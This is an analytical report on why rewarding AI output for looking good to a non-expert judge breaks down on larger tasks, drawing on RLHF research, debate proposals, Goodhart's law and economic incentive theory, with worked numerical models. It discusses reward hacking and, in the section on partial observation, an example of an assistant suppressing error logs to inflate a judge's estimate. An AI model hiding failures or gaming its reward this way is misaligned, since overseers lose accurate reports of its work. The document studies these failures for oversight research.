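# Why paying for answers that look good to a non-expert fails as tasks get larger

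## The argument and the setting it applies to

People who pay for expert work often cannot check it, so they pay for work that seems good to them. Developers train many AI systems in a similar way. A person or another AI system judges the output, and that judgment becomes the reward. Some AI safety researchers argue that this works tolerably on small tasks but fails on large ones, because it rewards the ability to win approval, and approval has less to do with quality as tasks get larger.

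Ought's *Delegating open-ended cognitive work*, the annotated slides of a 2019 talk by Andreas Stuhlmüller, gives a simple example. Stuhlmüller founded Ought, a research organisation that looked for ways to get useful answers out of people and machines that know more than the person asking. In the example, someone who wears glasses wonders whether to have laser eye surgery instead. One expert advises against it because the risk of complications outweighs the possible benefits. Another recommends it because over ten years the surgery will pay for itself in avoided costs and saved time. Stuhlmüller said in the talk itself that the two answers "look equally good", and the person asking doesn't know enough about the surgery or the experts to decide which of them should get the fee.

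Waiting to see how things turn out doesn't help the asker much, because the results of a decision like this can take years to arrive and may be hard to interpret. She also can't simply go through the experts' reasoning, since she consulted them because they know things she doesn't. Their answers would be easier to judge if she instead asked which factors the ten most relevant Reddit posts on the subject discuss. If one expert listed appearance, cost and the risk of complications, and the other listed fraud and cancer, she could read the ten posts and pay whoever described them better.

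The surgery question is the bigger of the two, although the answers to both fit in a sentence, because the asker would have to look into more before she could tell a good answer from a bad one. In this argument, the scale of a task means how much somebody has to check to know the quality of the work. That depends partly on the work's length, the number of steps and the links between them.

In this report, the expert is whoever does the work, whether a person or an AI system, and the judge is whoever evaluates it. A judge is a non-expert if she knows less about the task than the expert or can examine less of the work. The quality of the work is how good it is by the standard the judge would apply with unlimited time and knowledge. Its persuasiveness is how likely it is to win her approval, whatever its quality, and this is all the judge has to go on in the surgery case.

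### Reward modelling

Stuhlmüller asks his audience to imagine experts who do not care about the asker and want only the highest score she will give them. He doubts that one can ultimately treat real experts this way, but thinks the assumption is a good starting point. It is closer to literally true of an AI system in training, because the training process uses the score to change the system.

The score usually comes from reward modelling, which *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) set out as a research direction for getting AI systems to act as their users intend. The developer first collects a judge's verdicts, for example on which of a model's two answers to a question is better. The developer then fits a second model, the reward model, to predict those verdicts. In a common version, the reward model assigns each answer a number *r*, and the developer adjusts it until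 the probability that the judge prefers answer *a* to answer *b* is close to 1/(1 + e^(−(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)))). The judge should then prefer *a* about 73% of the time when it scores one point higher than *b*, and about 88% of the time when it scores two points higher. Finally, the developer trains the expert by reinforcement learning. The expert produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more frequent. Using a reward model saves labour, since training needs far more verdicts than people have time to give.

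A high score means that the judge would probably have approved of the answer. No part of this procedure measures whether the answer was right. If the judge tends to approve of a certain kind of wrong answer, an accurate reward model will give those answers high scores, and an inaccurate one will add errors of its own.

The method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when people give the verdicts, and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) when an AI judge does. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), both are still widely used for work that no program can check, such as creative writing and experiment design, and both have persistent problems. Human labels are expensive, and developers usually collect them in advance, so as training changes the model, its answers look less and less like the ones people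 judged. AI labels vary in quality, and a model in training can find answers that exploit the AI judge's errors.

The argument applies to tasks without a ground truth, meaning a record of whether the work is right that does not depend on the judge. If code has to pass hidden tests, the developer can reward the model for passing them instead of for persuading a judge, though the tests may have gaps. Many tasks have no such record. According to *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026), reward models for open-ended tasks still rely largely on human preference data, which is so scarce that they often teach stylistic habits instead of substance. The same paper treats rewards for long tasks as an open problem. In scientific work, feedback is rare and late, the parts depend on one another, and the standard for a good result may become clear only after a lot of experimenting.

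Elasky and his colleagues call the vulnerable form of reward modelling "naive". They don't define the word, but the simplest condition in their experiments is a fair guide to what it means. In that condition, one unaided judge scores the finished answer after seeing only the problem and that answer. The proposals for improving on this mostly change what information the judge gets. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "consultancy" for a setup in which a single AI system tries to convince a judge, who can ask it questions. This gives the judge more to read, but all of it comes from the system trying to convince them.

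Debate adds an opponent. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, illustrate this with the question of where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. A critic has the narrower job of looking for faults in an answer and reporting them to the judge. In the version Elasky and his co-authors test, the critic may also tell the judge that the answer is right.

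### The argument in four claims

The argument appears in the first version of a post that accompanied the 2026 paper. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal write in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that paying an expert according to how good an answer looks to a non-expert gives the expert an incentive to be as persuasive to the non-expert as possible. Persuasiveness sometimes goes with quality, especially on smaller tasks. But as the problem grows and quality becomes harder to inspect, "what is persuasive increasingly diverges from what is quality". The non-expert's limited attention, time and cognition add to this divergence.

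That is the whole of it. It takes three sentences, which serve to motivate the experiments and come with no evidence of their own, and Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) left the passage out when they rewrote the post in June. This is not much of a complaint, since many people share the worry and the paper is about something else. But the passage runs together several things that could be true or false separately:

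- Incentive claim: a reward that depends on how work looks to a non-expert judge is a reward for persuasiveness.
- Small-task claim: on small tasks, the more persuasive work is usually also the better work.
- Divergence claim: as task scale grows, persuasiveness and quality come apart.
- Limits claim: they come apart because the judge runs short of attention, time and understanding.

Taken strictly, the incentive claim is close to a definition, because persuasiveness is the chance of winning approval and experts are paid for approval. It is less clear whether experts respond by doing anything other than good work, which depends partly on what judges like. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people rated language models' answers over three rounds. They treated an answer's density and number of references as signs of quality, whether or not the references were credible or relevant, and sometimes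 rewarded fluency, length and the appearance of completeness. A model can supply these without getting better at the task. But the study shows only what some raters liked, and we would have to train a model on such ratings to find out whether it produces padded and over-referenced work.

An expert can become persuasive and wrong without intending to deceive anyone. Suppose a model produces many answers to the surgery question. Some quote exact savings over ten years, others admit that the evidence is thin, and raters prefer the exact figures even when nothing supports them. Answers with exact figures then score higher, and training makes them more common. This can happen even if the model has no representation of the rater and no information that the figures are bad. Similarly, a clinic that kept only the surgeons its patients rated highest could end up with surgeons who sincerely give persuasive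 but wrong advice.

Selection by reward is enough, then, provided that there is something to select. If a model never produces work that is both persuasive and wrong, training has nothing of the kind to amplify. (An expert that does model the judge is more worrying, because it can go looking for her blind spots.)

The original says only that the method "sometimes" works on small tasks, and that qualification is necessary. The one-sentence answers about surgery show that a task with a short answer isn't necessarily small. If the claim holds, it helps explain how the method could seem to work well for a long time, because developers can audit it most easily on tasks small enough to check, and those are the tasks on which it works. If the claim is false, rewarding answers for looking good fails even on small tasks, and scale has little to do with the failure.

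The argument depends mostly on the divergence claim, which is that the link between approval and quality weakens as tasks get larger, so that picking the best-liked work improves quality less and less. This can be true even if large pieces of work are no worse than small ones. Testing the claim properly would mean using the same judge and the same kind of expert on tasks of increasing size, with a ground truth at each size, and counting the false positives, the wrong answers that the judge accepts. False positives matter more than false negatives because, as Elasky and colleagues point out, rewarding a wrong answer teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas rejecting a right answer mostly just withholds a reward.

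Even if the gap does widen, the judge's limits might not be the reason. Larger tasks are usually harder for the expert too, so there may be more wrong answers for the judge to accept. The standard of quality may also get vaguer, in which case part of the apparent gap is disagreement about what good work is. And longer work has more room for things that please judges. One could test whether the judge's limits are the cause by keeping the work the same and changing her circumstances, for instance by giving her twice the time, to see whether the gap narrows.

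It also matters whether the judge lacks time or knowledge. Irving and colleagues imagine a judge faced with a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics she has never seen. With more time she could read more of the proof, but she would still need to learn concepts such as forgetful functors to understand it.

### Where the argument came from

The worry is about ten years older than the post. In 2016 Paul Christiano wrote about reward engineering, the problem of designing a reward so that a system that learns to earn a lot of it also behaves well. In his version, the judge is smarter than the expert but can still have trouble evaluating its work. Suppose the expert has to draw an original picture and instead copies an existing one with a few changes. The expert only has to look at one picture to make the copy, but the judge might have to compare it with every existing picture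 to establish that it is a copy, because however clever she is, she doesn't know which one the expert used.

jessicat (2016), in *Informed oversight*, a short wiki entry on the same problem, gives the condition under which the difficulty goes away. A strong agent oversees a weaker one. The weaker agent takes an action *y*, the strong agent values that action at *U*(*y*), and the reward it actually hands out is *B*(*y*), its estimate of that value. If the estimate is "efficient" relative to the weaker agent, meaning roughly that the weaker agent cannot predict which way the estimate will err, then chasing the reward and chasing the value come to the same thing.

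We can write *B*(*y*) = *U*(*y*) + *e*(*y*), where *e* is the judge's error. If the expert expects the same error whatever it does, it may as well maximise *U*. But if it can foresee a large positive error for a particular action, it has a reason to take that action. Copying the picture is one such action. The condition is demanding, because the judge has to be well informed about what the expert knows best, which is how it came to do what it did.

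Two years later, Irving and colleagues arranged tasks by how much a person can do to supervise them. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as picking up a block with a robot gripper, and a system can learn those by imitation. A person may be unable to make a robot with unnatural controls do a backflip but can recognise one, so reward based on human verdicts suits that kind of task. In a third group of tasks, the person cannot judge the result unaided because the behaviour is too hard to follow or the flaw too subtle. Irving and colleagues proposed debate for this group, along with a formal theory of what debate could achieve. They also noted that the best answer to a question may be too long to show a judge at all. Their example was a 100-page summary of the effectiveness of quantitative easing, the policy under which a central bank buys bonds to stimulate the economy.

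Stuhlmüller's talk described human experts and AI systems in the same terms. Ought compared the problem to one faced by donors who fund cancer research and want to rule out dead ends quickly. The researchers want this too, but they also want to look impressive, publish papers and advance their careers. Economists study such conflicts as principal–agent problems, usually assuming that the person paying eventually sees at least some of the outcome. Ought asked what to do when the payer can see neither the outcome nor the full reasoning. It proposed breaking the task of judging a large question into smaller questions that a judge can settle, and was testing this with human participants.

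Earlier work contained every part of the argument by 2019. The 2026 post added a compact statement centred on task scale, whereas the earlier work had mostly discussed experts who know more or think better than the judge.

### Larger tasks, more capable experts and weaker judges

A verdict can become less reliable because the task gets larger, the expert gets more capable, or the judge gets weaker. People who write about the subject tend to shift between these causes, but the argument as stated is about the size of the task.

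An expert can be far more capable than the judge and still be easy to supervise. A novice at Go cannot assess a single move by AlphaZero, a program that plays better than any human, but she can count the score when the game is over. The judge can also be more capable than the expert and still fail, as with the copied picture, because there is too much to compare. Similarly, an economist who has an hour to assess a colleague's 100-page summary of quantitative easing may know the subject as well as the colleague does but struggle because the summary is so long.

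Experiments have mostly focused on the gap between the experts and the judge. AI systems outperformed people on few tasks when Irving and colleagues wrote, so they suggested letting the experts see something hidden from the judge. This gives the experts an advantage in knowledge instead of reasoning. Kenton and colleagues answered that hidden information is only part of the gap that matters in the long run, and that experiments should ideally use judges who are also worse at skills such as mathematics and logic. Both suggestions are sensible, but neither makes the task larger.

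The experiments of Elasky and colleagues also apply directly to the capability gap and only by analogy to task scale, because every task was a single question with a single answer. They paired stronger critics with weaker judges and measured the gap by having each model attempt the tasks alone. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles about finding the rule behind a few example grids, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% and its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%. On programming problems, the most closely matched pair solved 73.7% and 65.2%. Because the puzzles were so much harder than the programming problems, Elasky and colleagues note that they cannot cleanly separate the critic's advantage over the judge from broader differences in capability.

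Task scale should be measured on the work itself, in pages, steps, or dependencies between steps, so that we can then ask how a particular judge fares as the number goes up. How much a judge has to check depends on what she already knows. One who has studied category theory, for example, has less to look up in that enormous proof. If scale meant how much a given judge had to check, the same task would count as larger whenever the judge knew less, and the divergence claim could amount to no more than the claim that ignorant judges make mistakes.

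In real cases, the three usually occur together. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* gives the example of an AI system that writes a report whose science and implications its readers do not understand, so they cannot give feedback that would improve it. Such a report may be long, its author may know more than its readers, and the readers may be short of time. If they approve a bad report, one cannot tell from the approval alone which of these caused the mistake.

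## A worked model of reward, checking and task size

The two models below isolate the effect of task size by keeping the same expert and judge and changing only the length of the work. They are illustrations, and their numbers don't come from an experiment, but they show which assumptions the argument needs.

### When it pays to leave a mistake in

Suppose a piece of work has *n* steps, and the expert knows that one of them contains an error that spoils the whole. The judge has time to check *k* steps, which she picks at random. She recognises the error if she checks the step that contains it, and approves the work unless she finds it. She therefore catches the error with probability *k*/*n*, or with certainty if she can check every step. The expert receives a payment *R* if she approves and nothing otherwise. Correcting the error costs the expert *c*.

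An expert who corrects the error ends up with *R* − *c*. One who leaves it in gets *R* with probability 1 − *k*/*n*. Correcting it is worthwhile only if *kR*/*n*, the payment the expert can expect to lose by leaving it in, is greater than *c*.

Let *k* = 5, *R* = 100 and *c* = 20. In work of 10 steps, an expert who leaves the error in loses 50 on average, so correcting it is better. At 25 steps the average loss is 20, equal to the cost of the correction, and in longer work the expert does better to leave the error in. If the judge had twice the time and could check 10 steps, the limit would rise to 50 steps. To keep the incentive constant, she has to increase the number of steps she checks in proportion to the length of the work.

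Her approval also becomes weaker evidence that the work is sound as the work gets longer. Suppose half of all such work contains the error. If she approves a five-step piece, it is certainly sound, but the chance falls to 56% for a 25-step piece and 53% for a 50-step piece, barely above the 50% chance before she checked.

The model overstates how well judges catch errors, since real judges miss some of the errors they look at, and experts can often guess where judges will look. It also understates the expert's work by assuming they already know where the error is. If the expert first had to search for it, at a cost of 2 per step, *c* would be 2*n* and the incentive would disappear above 15 steps.

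The meaning of *c* is less obvious for an AI system in training, which pays nothing to get a step right. The closest equivalent is the approval that the correct version loses, as with the surgery answers that gave no exact figures. If the correct and flawed versions were equally pleasing and equally easy to produce, *c* would be zero, and even rare checks would give the correct one a higher average reward. So in training, the first model predicts trouble only where errors make an answer more appealing to the judge.

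### Picking the answer that looks best

The second model deals with that appeal directly. The expert produces many answers, each with some quality *q* and some persuasiveness *p*. Here *p* covers only the appeal that owes nothing to quality, such as fluent prose or a confident tone. Across answers, *q* and *p* are independent, with an average of zero and a variance of one. The judge gives each answer the score

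score = α*q* + β*p*,

where α is the weight that quality gets and β is the weight that persuasiveness gets. Quality counts only as far as the judge can check it, so α is *k*/*n*, or 1 if she can check everything. The other weight stays at 0.5 whatever the length, on the assumption that she can take in a confident tone without checking anything.

The correlation between score and quality is then α/√(α² + β²). With *k* = 5 again, it is 0.89 for a five-step task and 0.20 for a fifty-step task.

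Suppose that *q* and *p* follow normal distributions and the developer keeps the best-scoring of 100 answers. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution averages about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. Multiplying 2.51 by the correlation between score and quality gives the winning answer's expected quality, and multiplying it by β/√(α² + β²) gives its expected persuasiveness, both in standard deviations above the mean. At five steps, the winning answer's expected quality is 2.24 and its expected persuasiveness is 1.12. At fifty steps, they are 0.49 and 2.46.

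| Steps in the work | Chance of catching a single error | Expected loss from leaving it in | Correlation of score with quality | Quality gained by picking the best of 100 | Persuasiveness gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 100 | 0.89 | 2.24 | 1.12 |
| 10 | 50% | 50 | 0.71 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 25 | 20% | 20 | 0.37 | 0.93 | 2.33 |
| 50 | 10% | 10 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 2.46 |
| 100 | 5% | 5 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 2.50 |

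Picking the best-liked answer improves quality in every row, but the gain shrinks with each row. Choosing from more answers doesn't help much. If the developer kept the best-liked of 10,000 fifty-step answers instead of the best-liked of 100, the gain in quality would rise from 0.49 to 0.76 and the gain in persuasiveness from 2.46 to 3.78.

The divergence depends largely on keeping β fixed. A judge who knew she had checked only a tenth of the work might give less weight to its tone. If β fell in proportion to α, the correlation would stay at 0.89 at any length. (The model leaves out random variation in which steps she checks, which would add some noise even then.) The divergence claim therefore assumes that judges reach the limit of what they can check while still forming impressions of the rest, and that they keep trusting those impressions.

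### Goodhart's law

The second model is a simple case of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart remarked in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when people rely on them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version is better known: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen. In the regressional variant, the measure equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high measure also selects for noise. This happens in the second model, where persuasiveness is the noise. Manheim and Garrabrant consider it unavoidable with any inexact measure.

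*Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are part of the world they act in, calls regressional Goodhart the easiest form to beat, because one can use Bayes' rule to discount the score. In the second model, a judge who knew the weights would expect 0.8 units of quality for each point of score at five steps and 0.38 at fifty. This would stop her from overestimating the winner. But the discount is the same for every answer of a given length, so their ranking stays the same and training would still favour the same ones.

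The other variants are harder to discount. In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes the measure into a range where its relationship with the goal no longer holds. In causal Goodhart, someone acts on the measure, or on something connected to it, and this breaks the relationship. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Longer answers may be better only because informative answers tend to be long. A reward model that learned to give higher scores to longer answers would then select for longer answers that are no better.

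The fourth variant, adversarial Goodhart, involves a second party with its own goals, like the expert in the first model. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of colonial India, where the British authorities supposedly paid for dead cobras and people responded by breeding cobras to kill. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* describes its experiments as unlikely to capture this variant, because the models in them were too weak to manipulate the reward deliberately, and warns that its results might not hold for stronger models.

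The second model also assumes that no answer is vastly more persuasive than the rest. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows how much this assumption matters. The paper defines the measure as the goal plus an independent discrepancy, and ε as the standard deviation of the discrepancy divided by that of the goal. The correlation between measure and goal is then 1/√(1 + ε²), which is the second model's formula with ε = β/α. In that model, ε is 0.5 at five steps and 5 at fifty.

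El-Mhamdi and Hoang find only a very weak form of Goodhart's law when the goal and the discrepancy are both normally distributed. Among the top-scoring options, the correlation between measure and goal falls towards zero, but extremely slowly. The result is worse if the discrepancy has a thicker tail than the goal and follows a power law, which makes extreme values far more common than in a normal distribution. The correlation among the top-scoring options can then become negative, so that further selection does harm. As a rough guide for such cases, they suggest that if the correlation across all options is 0.9, keeping fewer than the top 49% can be counterproductive. Keeping only the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

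By that standard, even the judge of five-step work, with her correlation of 0.89, should not be picking one answer out of a hundred. Whether the standard applies depends on how persuasiveness is distributed, which the argument does not specify. Ordinary differences in tone and fluency may well be close to normally distributed, but an answer that happens to exploit a fault in the reward model could be a huge outlier.

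### Paying for part of a job

Economists worked out a closely related problem long before anyone trained a language model. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, considered a worker with several duties, only some of which the employer can measure. Their main example is the proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills on the test. (Holmstrom and Milgrom also cite a teacher in South Carolina whom the authorities caught in 1989 passing test answers to her geography classes.)

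They derive how strongly the employer should reward the measured task. If we leave out measurement noise and the worker's dislike of risk, the best reward per unit of measured effort is

*B*₁ − *xB*₂,

where *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task, and *x* is how much unmeasured effort the worker drops for each extra unit of measured effort. Suppose that *B*₁ is 10 and *x* is a half. If *B*₂ is also 10, the reward should be 5. If *B*₂ is 20, it should be zero, even though the employer values the measured task and can measure it perfectly. If the two tasks help each other, *x* is negative and the employer should reward the measured one more.

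Under some further assumptions, the best arrangement is a fixed wage. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove this for a building contractor when the client can measure punctuality but not attention to detail. They assume that the job is worthless without attention to detail and that time spent on one leaves less for the other. A bonus for punctuality then does more harm than good, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk. They think this explains why home renovation contracts seldom reward finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive. Commercial construction contracts often do, because the work is more standardised and the buyer can monitor its quality.

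A developer can't copy this solution. The contractor on a fixed wage still does some work because, in this theory, people enjoy working up to a point and will follow instructions when they lose nothing by it. But in reinforcement learning, a model learns nothing if every answer gets the same reward. The closest equivalent to a fixed wage is a weak incentive, such as a shorter training run or a penalty for moving far from the original model. In the second model, we could imitate this by keeping the best of 10 fifty-step answers instead of the best of 100. Persuasiveness then rises by 1.51 instead of 2.46, but quality also rises less, by 0.30 instead of 0.49.

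According to *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026), Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield made the link to AI in 2019. They treated the reward model as a contract and reward hacking as a result of the contract's gaps. Reward hacking means raising the reward by exploiting its errors instead of doing the task better. Wang and Huang later applied Holmstrom and Milgrom's framework directly in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026). In their model, quality has many dimensions and the evaluation covers only some of them. The expert has limited effort and is driven partly by the reward and partly by what the developer wants. They prove that the expert puts too little effort into the dimensions that the evaluation misses.

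For example, suppose two dimensions are equally important, one is covered and the other is not, and the reward accounts for 80% of the expert's motivation. If quality in each dimension rises with the square root of effort, the expert puts 96% of the effort into the covered dimension, although an even split would be best.

Wang and Huang then consider an AI system that gets more tools. Each tool adds a way for the work to go wrong, and so does each pair of tools that interact, since the system may misuse the output of one as input to the other. If the developer's evaluation budget grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools, the share of these possible failures it covers falls towards zero. The same arithmetic applies to the steps of a task. Because *n* steps form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, ten steps have 45 possible links and a hundred have 4,950.

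Suppose the error in the first model lies in a link between two steps, any two steps may be linked, and the judge can check five links. The expert's incentive to correct the error then disappears above seven steps instead of 25.

The conclusion depends on how many of the pairs matter. Wang and Huang assume that a fixed share of them do, however many tools there are. But people often organise large pieces of work so that fewer pairs matter. In a chain of 100 steps where each step uses only the result of the one before, only 99 pairs matter. Coverage is also a crude measure, since the evaluation might miss only the least important dimensions.

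Wang and Huang are less convincing when they answer the objection that a single evaluator could judge the whole piece of work at once. They argue that a single score gives only one dimension of feedback, and so leaves nearly all of quality uncontrolled. But a single score can depend on every dimension of quality. In their own model, the developer's objective is a single number, the weighted sum of all the dimensions, and an expert rewarded by that number would behave perfectly. The difficulty is that the evaluator can't work out that number.

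### When a few checks are enough

The first model assumes exactly one error, however long the work is. Suppose instead that a fixed share *s* of the steps are wrong. A judge who checks *k* steps then finds at least one error with a probability of about 1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*, which doesn't depend on the length of the work. If a tenth of the steps are wrong, five checks find an error 41% of the time, whether the work has fifty steps or five thousand. With 29 checks, the judge finds an error 95% of the time. For the same reason, the sample a pollster needs hardly depends on the size of the country.

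The judge can now recognise careless work, but a human expert on a fixed fee of 100 still has no reason to be careful in a task of 100 steps with ten errors. Correcting the errors costs 20 each, or 200 in total, while leaving them in puts only 41 of the fee at risk. If the fee grows with the length of the task, say to 1,000, then 410 is at risk and correcting the errors pays.

AI training may do better here, because one bad habit, such as inventing a figure whenever it lacks one, often produces many of a model's errors, and a single change can remove them all. A version of the model that gets 10% of its steps wrong will pass five random checks 59% of the time, and one that gets 2% wrong will pass 90% of the time. Training can pick up that difference however long the task is.

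This escape therefore works for frequent errors that the judge can recognise, but it works less well as the expert improves. Once each piece of work contains about one error, *s* is about 1/*n* and the chance of catching that error is back to roughly *k*/*n*. One error may be enough to ruin a long proof or a large program.

### Audits and penalties

When errors are rare, the judge can increase the penalty for them. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1968) treats crime as an economic choice, in which a person offends if the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and effort would bring elsewhere. In money terms, the expected gain from an offence is the income from it minus the expected punishment, which is the punishment multiplied by the chance of conviction. If offenders are indifferent to risk, halving the chance of conviction and doubling the punishment leaves the number of offences unchanged.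 It also saves money on police and courts.

In the first model, the expert corrects the error if the amount at stake exceeds *cn*/*k*. With the earlier numbers, that threshold is 200 for work of fifty steps, 400 for a hundred and 4,000 for a thousand. Instead of paying such fees, the judge can keep the fee at 100 and add a penalty for any error she finds. The penalty would have to exceed 100 at fifty steps and 300 at a hundred. Random audits therefore restore the incentive at any length, provided the amount at stake rises in proportion to *n*/*k*.

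This has limits with people. Becker noted that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when punishments are very high. The available estimates also suggested that offenders responded more to the chance of conviction than to the size of the punishment, which in his theory means they like risk. People also can't pay a fine larger than everything they own.

Some of these limits disappear in training. Standard reinforcement learning adjusts a model to raise its average reward, so the model behaves roughly as if it were indifferent to risk, and the developer can set a penalty of any size because no one has to pay it. But large, rare penalties make the reward noisy. When the penalty is just big enough to restore the incentive, its average effect is *c* and its standard deviation is about *c*√(*n*/*k*). The developer therefore needs on the order of *n*/*k* audited answers to detect the effect.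 At *k* checks each, that comes to about *n* checks in total, the same as checking one answer from beginning to end, so spreading the audits over many answers saves little labour.

The penalties also fall on good work if the judge makes mistakes. If she wrongly faults one sound step in a hundred and checks five steps per answer, she will penalise about 5% of perfect answers. As the penalties get larger, a model might learn to give judges less to fault rather than make fewer errors.

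Reward models make audits harder to use. They usually learn from comparisons, which don't record the size of a reward or penalty. And if a reward model can't distinguish sound answers from flawed ones, it will score them alike, however large the penalties in the audits it learned from. The developer would have to apply the audit results directly to the audited answers, so the reward model would save less labour than intended. Audits also don't help when the judge looks at the faulty step but doesn't understand it.

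### Waiting for the outcome

The judge could also pay later, once she knows how the work turned out. Firms sometimes do this by giving the worker a share in the long-term result. Holmstrom and Milgrom point to fast-food chains, in which franchisees kept at least 90% of their sales while managers of company-owned restaurants typically got no explicit incentive pay. On their theory, a franchisee can safely be given a strong incentive to sell because she also bears the loss if her restaurant declines in value. A manager with the same incentive might neglect the restaurant to raise this month's sales.

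A model in training owns nothing that could lose value later, but the developer can store its answers and reward them once the results are known. This is practical when results come quickly, as with a program that either runs or crashes, or a forecast about next week. It is much less practical for the advice on eye surgery, because the developer will have replaced the model long before the ten years are up.

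Developers can avoid the delay by training on old cases whose outcomes are already recorded. They may then have to keep the model from seeing those outcomes, and the habits rewarded on old cases have to carry over to new questions that have no recorded outcome.

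## Formal results on what a limited judge can learn

If the outcome comes too late to help, the judge has to decide from the part of the work she can see. In the audit model, chance determined which part she saw. Real experts often have some control over what the judge sees, and the theory below concerns how much she can still learn from them.

### Rewards based on a partial view

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study RLHF with a judge who sees only part of what an AI system does in each run. She estimates how good each run was, using her beliefs about the part she didn't see, and tends to prefer the run with the higher estimate. The developer then fits the reward model as if she had seen everything. They prove that the system that earns the most reward is the one whose work looks best to her on average.

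In the simplest example, an AI assistant sets up a computer. Installing a graphics driver is worth 1 point to the user. The assistant can then try to install CUDA, a toolkit for running programs on graphics cards, which adds 10 points if it works and subtracts 5 if it fails. The judge reads only a log. The assistant can suppress error messages so that the log doesn't show a failed installation, but this subtracts one more point because the user dislikes it.

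So if a log doesn't mention CUDA, either the assistant stopped after installing the driver, for a total of 1, or it hid a failure, for a total of −5. If the judge thinks these are equally likely, she values the run at −2. She values a visible failure at −4, so hiding the failure raises her estimate by 2 points but leaves the user 1 point worse off.

The table gives the average value of each course of action, and how it looks to the judge, for two combinations of her suspicion and the chance that the installation works.

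| What the assistant does after installing the driver | True value (works 50% of the time) | As it looks to a judge with 50% suspicion | True value (works 10% of the time) | As it looks to a judge with 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

When the installation works half the time, RLHF trains the assistant to hide errors. Logging the errors would score better only if the judge were more than 83% sure that a silent log conceals a failure. Lang and colleagues call this kind of hiding deceptive inflation. A system shows it if, compared with some reference behaviour, it looks better to the judge and she overestimates it by more on average. The reference here is the behaviour that would be best for the user.

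When the installation rarely works, the assistant should stop. But a very suspicious judge takes stopping as a sign of a hidden failure, so RLHF teaches the assistant to attempt an installation that will probably fail, to show that it isn't hiding anything. This is overjustification, in which the system accepts a worse result so that the judge underestimates its work less. A doctoral student does something similar by spending a whole weekly meeting on a detailed account of last week's work, which leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

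In the second case, an attempt with hidden errors looks better than stopping however suspicious the judge is, because it either succeeds visibly or leaves the same log as stopping.

The main theorem is that if the best-looking behaviour differs from the best behaviour, the system RLHF produces must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof uses the fact that the gap between how good a system looks and how good it is equals the judge's average overestimation minus her average underestimation. The system RLHF selects looks better than the best system but is worse, so its gap is larger, which requires more overestimation or less underestimation. The result follows almost directly from the definitions, and it doesn't establish how often the best-looking behaviour differs from the best.

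The theorem also assumes that what happened fully determines what the judge sees, that the developer has unlimited comparisons, and that training finds the highest-scoring behaviour. Real judges don't weigh probabilities so neatly, but Lang and colleagues expect the problems to be at least as bad with them. The problem disappears if the judge sees everything, or if she knows exactly how the system behaves and reasons perfectly. In the second case, which Lang and colleagues call unrealistic, she can work out the system's average value even if she sees nothing.

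The length of the work does not appear in the theorem. Larger tasks make the problem worse only if more of the work goes unseen. Lang and colleagues expect this to happen as AI systems do more in the background and produce logs of thousands of lines.

A developer who knew the judge's beliefs could try to correct for them. But a successful CUDA installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant was suppressing errors, so the developer can learn from the judge's verdicts only the average value she places on those two outcomes. Her verdicts are consistent with her valuing suppressed errors highly, so even a developer with a perfect model of her beliefs could still end up rewarding error suppression. In four small simulations, the correction led to the best behaviour three times, and Lang and colleagues attributed one of those to luck.

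### Rewards that leave something out

Even a judge who sees everything may reward only the things she can measure. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a world in which the things people care about compete for limited resources and the reward covers only some of them. In their example, the designer of a content recommendation system cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but rewards only the first two. The site's value is the sum of all four quantities, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100.

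Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. As the system shifts resources towards what it is paid for, the total rises to 20, when all four stand at 5, and then falls. If nothing can go below zero, the system ends with revenue and engagement at about 7.1 each and the other two at zero, for a total of 14.1, which is lower than at the start. The system here uses up what the evaluation misses, whereas the expert in Wang and Huang's model only neglected it.

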